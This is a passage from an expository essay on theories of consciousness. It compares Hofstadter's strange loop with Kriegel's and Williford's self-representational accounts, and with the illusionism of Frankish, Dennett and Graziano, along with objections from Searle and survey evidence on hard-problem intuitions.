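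Kriegel's main rival is David Rosenthal, who holds that a state is conscious when a separate, higher-order thought represents it. On Rosenthal's theory, Ruth consciously sees the tomato because she also has a thought, usually an unconscious one, that she is seeing it. Kriegel objects that the experience's being *for her* is part of what it is like, so the state responsible for this must itself be conscious. If a third state had to make the second conscious, we would need a fourth, and so on, but a state that represents itself needs no further state to make it conscious.

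Kriegel doesn't rely on introspection to show that every conscious state has this feature, because people introspect only a few of their experiences, and introspecting might add the feature it finds. Levine replies that the second worry confuses two levels. On Rosenthal's theory, someone who introspects adds a third state, which makes her aware of the second. There is no reason to think that she also creates the second. Rosenthal can therefore accept the evidence of introspection, and Kriegel loses his main argument against him. Reports of selfless states are also a problem for Kriegel, since some meditators look for the feature and say that it isn't there.

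### Whether one state can have two parts

Levine also criticises Kriegel's account of qualitative character. Kriegel says that an experience has a bluish quality when it represents an object as tending to cause a certain response in the brain. He allows a list of responses, because creatures with different brains might still share the experience. Levine imagines Norma and Stella, who both see the sky as blue although their brains respond differently, and Norman, who sees it as yellow. The sky tends to cause one response in Norma, another in Stella and a third in Norman. Kriegel has to explain why Norma and Stella represent the sky as tending to cause the first two responses rather than all three. He can't appeal to the likeness between their experiences, since the list was supposed to explain that likeness.

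The objection most relevant to a comparison with Hofstadter is that a brain state can't represent itself. Many philosophers who want a scientific account of representation say, roughly, that a brain state represents what regularly causes it, and a state doesn't cause itself. Kriegel therefore proposes that the state has two parts. When someone sees a tomato, one part represents the tomato and the other represents the first part. The brain binds the two together, perhaps by making the neurons involved fire in step, as it may do when it combines representations of "red" and "square" to represent a red square. The second part then represents the whole state indirectly, much as a picture of the front of a house represents the house.

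Levine finds this unstable. When the brain combines "red" and "square", it ends up with one representation of one thing. If the two parts of Kriegel's state combined like that, neither would be left to represent the other. If they don't, Kriegel is calling two states one, and his theory is the same as Rosenthal's. Levine says Kriegel "exchanges the mystery of consciousness for the mystery of the Trinity". The comparison with seeing a house doesn't help, because a person who sees the front of a house isn't visually aware of the back, and Kriegel's theory requires her to be aware of the whole state.

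Kriegel had objected to Rosenthal's theory because it allows someone to have a higher-order thought about an experience that isn't there. If it seems to the person exactly as though they are seeing red, the missing experience appears to make no difference. Levine points out that the same could happen with the two parts in Kriegel's account if the second occurred without the first. He concludes that the awareness in conscious experience can't be reduced to representation.

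Hofstadter avoids some of these problems because his self-symbol represents a creature over many years and doesn't have to represent itself at a single instant. But that makes it a poor explanation of why a brief glimpse of a tomato is *for* anyone. Kriegel's proposal addresses that question, but it doesn't answer the main objection, because a zimbo could presumably have states with the structure he describes. Physics World's reviewer objected to Hofstadter more generally that nobody yet knows which attribute of a program would make it conscious.

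### Williford's sets and the geometry of a viewpoint

Williford has stayed closer to Hofstadter. Nenu notes that in a 2011 review Williford agreed with almost all of the theoretical claims in *I Am a Strange Loop*. In his own chapter of the 2006 volume, he used an unusual branch of set theory to show that a state that includes itself need not lead to an endless series. Standard set theory, like Russell's system, doesn't allow a set to be a member of itself. But mathematicians have worked out consistent theories that do. In one of these, there is a set *E* such that

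*E* = {tomato, *E*}

The set *E* contains a tomato and *E* itself, so writing it out in full would never end. But a diagram can describe it completely, with one arrow from *E* to the tomato and another from *E* back to itself. If an experience has this form, it can include an awareness of itself without requiring infinitely many further awarenesses. The model answers the charge that self-representation is incoherent, but it doesn't explain awareness, because being a member of a set is not the same as being an object of experience.

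Williford later turned to geometry. In *The Projective Consciousness Model and Phenomenal Selfhood* (2018), he and Daniel Bennequin, Karl Friston and David Rudrauf start from the fact that people experience space from somewhere. Nenu says that Hofstadter's ideas explicitly motivate this work. The model uses projective geometry, the mathematics of perspective. A simple transformation shows the principle. Take a point *x* metres to the side and *z* metres ahead, and move it to

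*x*′ = *x* / (1 + *z*), *z*′ = *z* / (1 + *z*)

Objects 1, 9 and 99 metres ahead move to depths of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, so the whole distance to the horizon fits within a depth of 1. Two parallel rails, each a metre from the centre, move to 0.5 from it at the first distance, 0.1 at the second and 0.01 at the third, so they draw together as real rails seem to. A different viewpoint needs a different transformation from the same family.

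Williford and colleagues combine this geometry with Friston's theory that a brain acts to reduce free energy, which roughly measures how badly its predictions fit its input. In their model, an organism uses the transformations to imagine how things would look from elsewhere, including where another person stands, and chooses actions by comparing the results. They use this model to distinguish several things that people conflate as subjective character: awareness of one's own experience before reflection, having a point of view, the sense that an experience is one's own, and awareness of oneself as others see one. These distinctions make the evidence on selfless states easier to interpret, since the meditators who no longer seemed to look out from any particular place may have lost their point of view but kept the awareness of their experience that comes before reflection.

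Experiments on perception can test the model because it has definite implications for how space appears to people. Hofstadter offered nothing this testable in 2007. But a video game uses the same kind of transformation to draw a scene from the player's position, and nobody thinks that the game sees the scene. Williford and colleagues would reply that the game doesn't use its viewpoint to predict, imagine and act on its own behalf. But a robot could do all of that, and we could still ask whether it experienced anything.

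## Whether experience could itself be an illusion

Kriegel and Williford each described a kind of self-representation that might account for experience, but a critic could still ask whether a system built either way would feel anything. Illusionists think this question persists because it is about a property that nobody has, and they want to explain why people are so sure they have it.

### What illusionists deny

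In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2016) imagines somebody who appears to move objects by thought alone. A scientist could accept that a psychic force exists and rebuild physics around it, argue that the person really does move the objects but by a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for a trick. Frankish thinks theorists of consciousness have the same three options. Chalmers takes the first, adding laws of nature that connect experience with the brain. Most physicalists take the second, saying that experience is real and that known science can explain it. Illusionists take the third, saying that experience is an illusion and trying to explain what produces it.

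Frankish denies that experiences have phenomenal properties, by which he means the "feels" that people seem to find when they attend to their experiences. When Ruth smells cinnamon, her brain enters a complicated state that affects her memory, appetite and mood. She can recognise this state when it recurs, but she can't make out its parts, so it seems to her to have one simple quality that she can't put into words. Frankish thinks no such quality exists. He doesn't deny that she smells and enjoys the cinnamon, and he says she is conscious, if that means having the kind of state that people describe as having a feel.

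Many physicalists hold a milder view, which Frankish calls weak illusionism. They say that the feel of cinnamon is a real, physical property of Ruth's brain state, and that she is wrong only in thinking it private or indescribable. Frankish argues that this position is unstable. Once its defenders deny that the feel has any odd properties, they have to say what it is besides a brain state that causes people to believe in feels, and if it is nothing more than that, they are illusionists too.

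It isn't obvious which view Hofstadter holds. Horgan (2024), in *Is God a Strange Loop?*, reports that Hofstadter agrees with Dennett in calling consciousness an "illusion". But Horgan takes him to mean that conscious thoughts often mislead people and are trivial compared with the computation underlying them. Someone could accept that and still think that experiencing cinnamon really feels like something. Hofstadter goes much further when he accepts that we are all unconscious but believe otherwise.

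### Dennett's attack on qualia

Philosophers often call the supposed feels qualia. In "Quining Qualia" (1988), Dennett imagined two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who have both stopped enjoying a coffee they used to love. Chase says that the coffee tastes the same to him but his standards have changed. Sanborn says that his standards are the same but the coffee tastes different to him. Dennett asks how either of them could know. Chase's sense of taste might have changed slowly, and his memory with it. If he can't tell whether his qualia have changed or only his reaction to them, he doesn't know his qualia in the direct and certain way philosophers have supposed. And if his reaction is part of how the coffee tastes, the taste is not a simple quality that stays the same whatever he thinks of it. A defender of qualia can reply that Chase's memory is at fault, and that he still knows how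 the coffee tastes now. That seems fair, but Chase still can't reliably tell whether it tastes the same from one day to the next.

Dennett's other argument, in *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), is that the sense organs convert light, sound and pressure into trains of nerve impulses, and nothing further into the brain converts the impulses back into colours and sounds. A screen can recreate the original colours from the pattern on a DVD, but the brain has no screen and nobody to watch one, so it only has to use the information.

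Afterimages make it hard to believe that experience is an illusion. If you stare at an American flag printed in green, black and yellow and then look at a white wall, you will seem to see red stripes. Dennett says that your brain represents a red stripe without containing anything red. He therefore rejects the inference that there must be a red stripe in your mind because there is none on the wall, in your eye or in your brain. Even a reviewer for Inference who rejects illusionism agrees that the brain can represent red without containing anything red, and notes that the American eagle represents a large country without being large.

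Dennett instead compares what people find when they look inward to the user illusion that a computer's designers create. When a person drags a picture of a document to a picture of a bin, the machine marks part of its storage as free. The machine contains no document or bin, but the pictures let her control it without understanding how it works. Similarly, the lovely smell that Ruth tells Paul about would be a simplified stand-in for events in her brain, which lets her remember, compare and talk about them. Frankish notes that Dennett limited the comparison, because the brain has no inner display or inner user. The illusion appears in what Ruth judges and says about her inner life, and it arises because her brain's subsystems have only limited access to one another.

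### The hard question

Dennett thought that most researchers stop too early. They trace a signal from the eye until it "enters consciousness", then leave the rest to the person, who supposedly takes over and enjoys the result. In *Consciousness Explained* he asked what he came to call the hard question: "And then what happens?" The brain also has to notice a smell, like it and remember it, so these effects need explaining too. He expected that a full explanation of them would leave no hard problem.

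To suggest what might replace qualia, Dennett describes how the computer scientist Donald Knuth designed TeX, a typesetting program. Knuth put "virtual glue" between words to space them evenly along a line. He gave it only the properties the job required, so it stretches and shrinks like elastic glue but has no shine or smell. Dennett proposes that the brain may similarly use virtual paint. This paint would have to do whatever people think colour qualia do, such as making ripe fruit stand out from leaves, but nothing in the brain would have to be coloured.

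The hard question is also a problem for people who believe in qualia. *Consciousness is not what it seems* (Frankish 2025) describes someone looking at a street scene on a screen. During a flicker, one car changes from red to green, and she doesn't notice. Experiments have shown that people often miss changes this large. If her qualia changed when the car did, she is wrong about her own qualia. If they change only once she has noticed the new colour, she can't have used them to notice it, and it is hard to see what they are for.

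A realist (someone who thinks qualia exist) can accept that the viewer is wrong about her qualia and still hold that she has them. The example is mainly a problem for those who think nobody can be mistaken about how things seem to them. The hard question is more difficult for realists to avoid. A realist who thinks the feel of a burn makes people pull their hands away has to explain how, and one who thinks the feel does nothing has to explain why people talk about it.

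### The argument from what people say

Frankish's best argument starts from that last difficulty. Ruth says that the smell was lovely and that no brain scan could capture it. Even most opponents of physicalism accept that her neurons alone could explain why she says this, which is why her zombie twin would say the same. But if we can fully explain why people believe in something without supposing that it exists, as we might with flying saucers, their belief is no longer evidence for it. Chalmers described this argument in 1996 and acknowledged its force but didn't accept its conclusion.

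He relies on his claim that Ruth knows her experience simply by having it, which he calls acquaintance. Frankish replies that she can't think about the smell, remember it or mention it to Paul unless her brain represents it, and a representation can be wrong. So any certainty that acquaintance gave her would not make her thoughts about the smell certain.

In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), an article dedicated to Dennett, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano makes the same point with two arrows. Arrow A runs from the brain to a feeling and stands for the hard problem. Arrow B runs from the feeling back to the neurons that produce speech, and he thinks few theorists have tried to explain it. He compares the feeling to the pattern of blood flow in a person's head. The pattern is real, but nobody can report it by looking inward, because the brain doesn't represent it in a form that reaches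 thought. So "Ruth says she has experiences because she has them" is an incomplete explanation.

These arguments work best against people who think experience is something over and above the brain. For a physicalist who identifies the feel of cinnamon with a state of Ruth's brain, Arrow B is just one group of neurons affecting another. To persuade that physicalist, Frankish has to rely on his claim that weak illusionism is unstable. In *What is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia agrees with Frankish that there is no tenable middle position and that physicalists should call experience an illusion. But he rejects physicalism, partly because he thinks its version of illusionism leaves people with no rational basis for their judgments about consciousness.

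In a 2016 paper published alongside Frankish's, Dennett argued that illusionism should be the default theory of consciousness, which researchers should work out in detail and abandon only if it fails. He relied on a comparison with stage magic that he had used before. In *Explaining the “Magic” of Consciousness*, he quotes the writer Lee Siegel, who found that when he said he was writing a book on magic, people asked whether he meant real magic. By "real magic" they meant miracles, not the conjuring that people can actually perform. Dennett thought people reject explanations of consciousness for the same reason, because any explanation that shows how the brain does it seems to be about something less than the real thing. The comparison is a good reason to look for a trick before revising physics, but a weaker reason to believe there is one, since an audience already knows that conjurors use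 tricks.

### Searle's pinch

In November 1995, John Searle reviewed *Consciousness Explained* and asked his readers to pinch their left forearms. He said the small pain that followed was the kind of thing a theory of consciousness has to explain, and that Dennett denied it existed. The New York Review of Books then printed Dennett's reply and Searle's answer to it.

Dennett wrote that consciousness would remain a mystery until somebody found an utterly obvious intuition about it and showed that it was false. His candidate was the conviction that we know what we are talking about when we mention *that feeling*, the one that a pinch causes and that makes us react. Searle answered that intuitions can be false. Physicists have overturned some about space and time, and neurobiologists have shown that a pain in the arm isn't literally in the arm. But he argued that we can't separate how things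 seem from how they are with conscious states, as we can in those cases, because "the existence of the appearance is the reality in question".

Searle also thought Dennett went wrong by assuming that nothing exists unless scientists can verify it from the outside. He pointed out that back pain exists only when somebody feels it, yet it is an objective fact that many people have it. He is right that scientists can study subjective states, and this refutes one bad argument for illusionism. It doesn't affect Frankish's argument, because that argument concerns what causes people's reports and doesn't assume that only verifiable things exist.

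Frankish replies to Searle's main objection by distinguishing two senses of "seems". If a pain can seem to exist only by feeling painful, there is no gap between appearance and reality. But illusionists mean that a person's brain represents her as having a painful feel, and that representation could be false. Searle would say that this changes the subject, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept. The pinch still gives Searle some support, because most people who try it will be surer that it hurts, in his sense, than they are of any step in Frankish's reasoning. An illusionist can say that he predicted this certainty, but Searle's view predicts it too, so the prediction doesn't favour either side.

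Galen Strawson, who criticized the idea of a narrative self, also accused Dennett of denying consciousness. Davies (2020), in *Daniel Dennett’s brain*, quotes Strawson calling the theory "the silliest claim ever made". Dennett usually answered that consciousness exists but isn't what people think it is. Whether that amounts to denial depends on whether the word "consciousness" means how experiences feel, and much of their disagreement was about this.

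Physics World's reviewer found Hofstadter's loop quite convincing but rejected the part of his theory that the reviewer credited to Dennett, the claim that people are simply mistaken in thinking they are conscious. The reviewer wrote that critics "justly" renamed Dennett's book *Consciousness Denied*, but conceded that people can be mistaken about anything and concluded that the true explanation of consciousness will have to refute Dennett. Searle thought the claim refuted itself. Accepting the loop while rejecting Dennett's claim is at least coherent, because a brain could represent itself in a loop without being wrong about whether it has experiences.

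### Who is fooled

The reviewer for Inference raises a different objection. In an illusion, something appears other than it is, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. Whenever something appears some way, there is something it is like for it to appear so. If consciousness were an illusion, then, nothing could appear any way, and there would be nobody for anything to appear to. A defender who proposes an inner observer has to explain that observer's consciousness, and then perhaps another observer's, without end.

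Hofstadter replaces the series of observers with a circle. In *I Am a Strange Loop* he calls the "I" a "hallucination hallucinated by a hallucination", so there is no further observer to look for. Taken literally, this works no better than two hands drawing each other, because a hallucination produced only by itself would never start.

The careenium suggested a better answer, that the system as a whole has a false description of itself. The brain exists before any self-symbol forms in it, so whatever does the hallucinating is not itself a hallucination. Frankish says much the same. He allows that something in the brain represents its own sensory states, but he says that many simple subsystems react to these representations, and that the only audience needed is the whole organism, or at least its central nervous system. The circle does describe what happens later, when Ruth's existing self-symbol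 shapes how she represents herself next.

This stops the regress of observers but leaves open what "appear" means, since things can seem a certain way to someone in two senses. In the first, it seems to Ruth that Paul is annoyed with her if she is inclined to judge that he is. A spam filter can misclassify a letter from a bank in something like this sense without experiencing anything. The second sense involves experience. When a stick in water looks bent to Ruth, realists say that she has a visual experience as well as an inclination to judge, and that the experience would have the same character even if she made no judgment about it. The regress objection fails if seeming is only judgment, because a system can represent something falsely without anything inside it having an experience. The objection succeeds if seeming is always felt, because a felt illusion of feeling would already be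 a feeling.

Dennett denied that there is a felt kind of seeming in addition to our judgments about how things seem. *The Logic of Appearance* describes his position as the claim that how things seem to us never differs from how we think they seem. This position, which he called "first-person operationalism", rules out being conscious of something without believing that one is. He based it on experiments such as colour phi, and anyone who rejects his interpretation of them can still believe in felt seeming.

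In a 2025 chapter, Frankish tries to explain felt seeming as something richer than a bare belief. When someone has a yellow afterimage, their brain reacts as it does to yellow things, with the same associations, emotions and bodily changes, even if they know that the wall they are looking at is white. He proposes that the experience is this pattern of reactions. An illusion of qualia would then consist of the reactions that qualia would have caused, including a firm belief in qualia, and wouldn't require any qualia. He compares a sincere report that something seems yellow to a fire alarm that plays a recording of someone shouting that the alarm is going off. The recording can't be wrong, because playing it is part of what the alarm does when it goes off. This explains why we don't correct people about how things seem to them. A realist about qualia will still ask why the reactions feel like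 anything, and Frankish will answer that they don't feel like anything in the sense the realist means.

The strange loop can explain how a creature makes lasting mistakes in its judgments about itself. The loop contains a lasting description of the creature that leaves out the neurons and affects what the creature says and does, so a mistake in the description will be stable and hard to correct. The loop can explain how things seem in a felt way only if that feeling is itself a kind of judgment or reaction. Dennett's zimbo, a zombie that monitors its own states, would have the whole loop. Also, the hallucination Hofstadter describes is mainly about the "I" as a solid thing that moves the body. Someone could give up that belief, as some meditators say they have, and still think that cinnamon has an indescribable smell. Hofstadter has to explain that second belief to be an illusionist about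 experience as well.

### Why people report a hard problem

In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (2018) asks why people say things like "It is hard to see how consciousness could be physical". He calls this the meta-problem and counts it among the easy problems, because making such a remark is behaviour and some mechanism must produce it. *Papers on consciousness*, a list of his work, traces his interest in the problem to his time as Hofstadter's student at Indiana. He wrote a paper there on the odd fact that scientists should be able to explain what people say about consciousness even if they can't explain consciousness itself. He is not an illusionist, but he says he would be one if he were a materialist.

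A solution would have to explain several common judgments. People judge that no account of the brain's functions explains experience, and that experience is simple or not physical. They also judge that one can't know from the outside what it is like to be a bat, and that a physical duplicate of a person might feel nothing.

One can read the strange loop as an answer. Ruth perceives herself only through her symbols, so her self-symbol records that she is smelling cinnamon but nothing about how her neurons are firing. If a scientist tells her that the smell is a pattern of firing, she finds nothing in her idea of the smell that matches this description and concludes that the smell must be something else. Hofstadter's careenium, which sincerely reports that only its ideas drive it, already has dualist intuitions.

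Being unable to perceive our neurons isn't enough to explain why experience seems ineffable. People can't perceive the neurons behind their belief that Paris is in France either, yet few people think that this belief has an ineffable quality. Hofstadter still needs to explain why smells and pains seem mysterious when most beliefs don't. One possible explanation, from Frankish, is that a sensory state has many emotional and bodily effects at once, which introspection presents as a single feel.

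One of the six hypotheses in Graziano's article comes close to describing a strange loop with a mechanism. According to the global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems, including those for speech and memory. Graziano adds that the brain also builds a simplified model of this workspace, whose content enters the workspace too. The workspace alone would let a person say that there is an apple in front of him, and the model lets him add that he has an experience of the apple. He will describe the experience as intangible because the model leaves out the workspace's machinery. The proposal also explains why brains would represent their own representations, which Hofstadter's account did not. Any controller works better with a model of what it controls, and the contents of the workspace largely determine what a person does. Graziano's own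 2011 theory is that the brain models its attention, but he thinks the two accounts may describe the same underlying process.

He also prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion", because he doubts that brains would have evolved to spend energy modeling something that doesn't exist. Hofstadter's marble among the envelopes is a caricature, because the layers of paper that felt like a marble were real.

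Philosophers still dispute what would follow if one of these explanations is right. Frankish (2019) asks what could justify continued confidence in experience once we had explained away all our intuitions about it. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, replies that each of the main positions on the hard problem can explain the reports in its own way, and that we cannot tell which explanation is correct. White's point seems right as long as the explanations remain sketches. A detailed mechanism that predicted which states people find mysterious would make realism harder to defend, though realists could still appeal to acquaintance.

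### How common the intuitions are

Chalmers assumed that most people share these intuitions, but called this a question for experiments. In 2010, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery reported that most philosophers denied that a robot could see red or feel pain. Other people also tended to deny that it could feel pain, but generally agreed that it could see red. *No Problem* (2019) extended this work across cultures and concluded that the philosophers' concept of experience, which covers both seeing red and feeling pain, is not widespread. Chalmers suggests instead that people take "see red" to mean only that the robot detects red.

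In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz tested directly whether people have the intuition that it does. He told 58 people that every pain involves activity in one region of the brain, and that every sample of water consists of H₂O. They rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Of the 58, 81 per cent agreed that activity in the region fully explains pain, and 79 per cent that the feeling of pain *is* just that activity. The average rating for the explanation of pain was 4.38, the same as for water. In a second survey of 64 people, some of whom read no background story, 81 and 77 per cent agreed with these two statements about pain. From these and two further studies, Díaz concludes that few people have the intuition, and that factors unrelated to the nature of consciousness produce it in those who do.

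The results are a real difficulty for anyone who thinks the illusion is universal, but they are less decisive than they look. An average of 4.38 for water is only mild agreement with something people learn at school, so the scale may not measure conviction well. People in the first survey also read that the location of the activity "determines the qualitative character" of the pain, which nearly gave them the answer. In the second survey, people agreed significantly more readily about water than about pain. A person may also accept on a scientist's authority that pain is brain activity and still be baffled by how it could be.

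The strange-loop answer implies that nearly everyone should be disposed to find experience puzzling, because everyone's neurons are hidden from them. If further surveys showed that most people aren't, even after careful prompting, the answer would be wrong or would apply mainly to philosophers. *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* (2023) instead attributes the puzzlement to the general ways that people think about minds and bodies.

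### Why the view is so hard to accept

The French philosopher François Kammerer, who is sympathetic to illusionism, thinks its defenders also have to explain why people can't even make sense of the suggestion that they seem to be in pain but aren't. People have no such trouble with the illusion in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The lines still look unequal after someone measures them with a ruler, but nobody finds it hard to understand how they could look that way and be equal. Chalmers describes Kammerer's problem as explaining why illusionism is so hard to accept.

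Frankish remarks that evolution may have built the illusion in. That would explain why it persists, as the illusion with the lines does, but not why people can't make sense of the idea that experience is an illusion. Kammerer suggests that humans have a built-in way of thinking about appearances, on which being fooled by an appearance always involves having an experience. The idea that experience itself is a false appearance then seems contradictory. If he is right, the regress objection is a product of how people think about illusions and is not evidence about whether experience is real. But a realist can reply that people think of appearances this way because appearances do involve experience, and Kammerer would need independent evidence about how the mind handles the concept.

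The argument has continued since Dennett's death in April 2024. *Life and experience as irreducible dimensions of nature*, published in July 2026, calls the failure to explain experience in physical terms "a structural impossibility". It compares experience to a third dimension, which nobody can reach by moving within the other two. The comparison illustrates the realist position but assumes that the extra dimension exists, which illusionists deny. We would expect thirty years without an agreed explanation if experience were irreducible, but also if researchers had been trying to explain something that doesn't exist.

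Others worry that illusionism does away with whatever makes suffering matter. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) replies that illusionists offer a different account of what consciousness is and why it has value, rather than denying its value. On such an account, a burn could be bad for Ruth because it distresses her, fills her attention and makes her want it to stop. A reader persuaded by Searle's pinching example might answer that these effects are bad only because the burn hurts.
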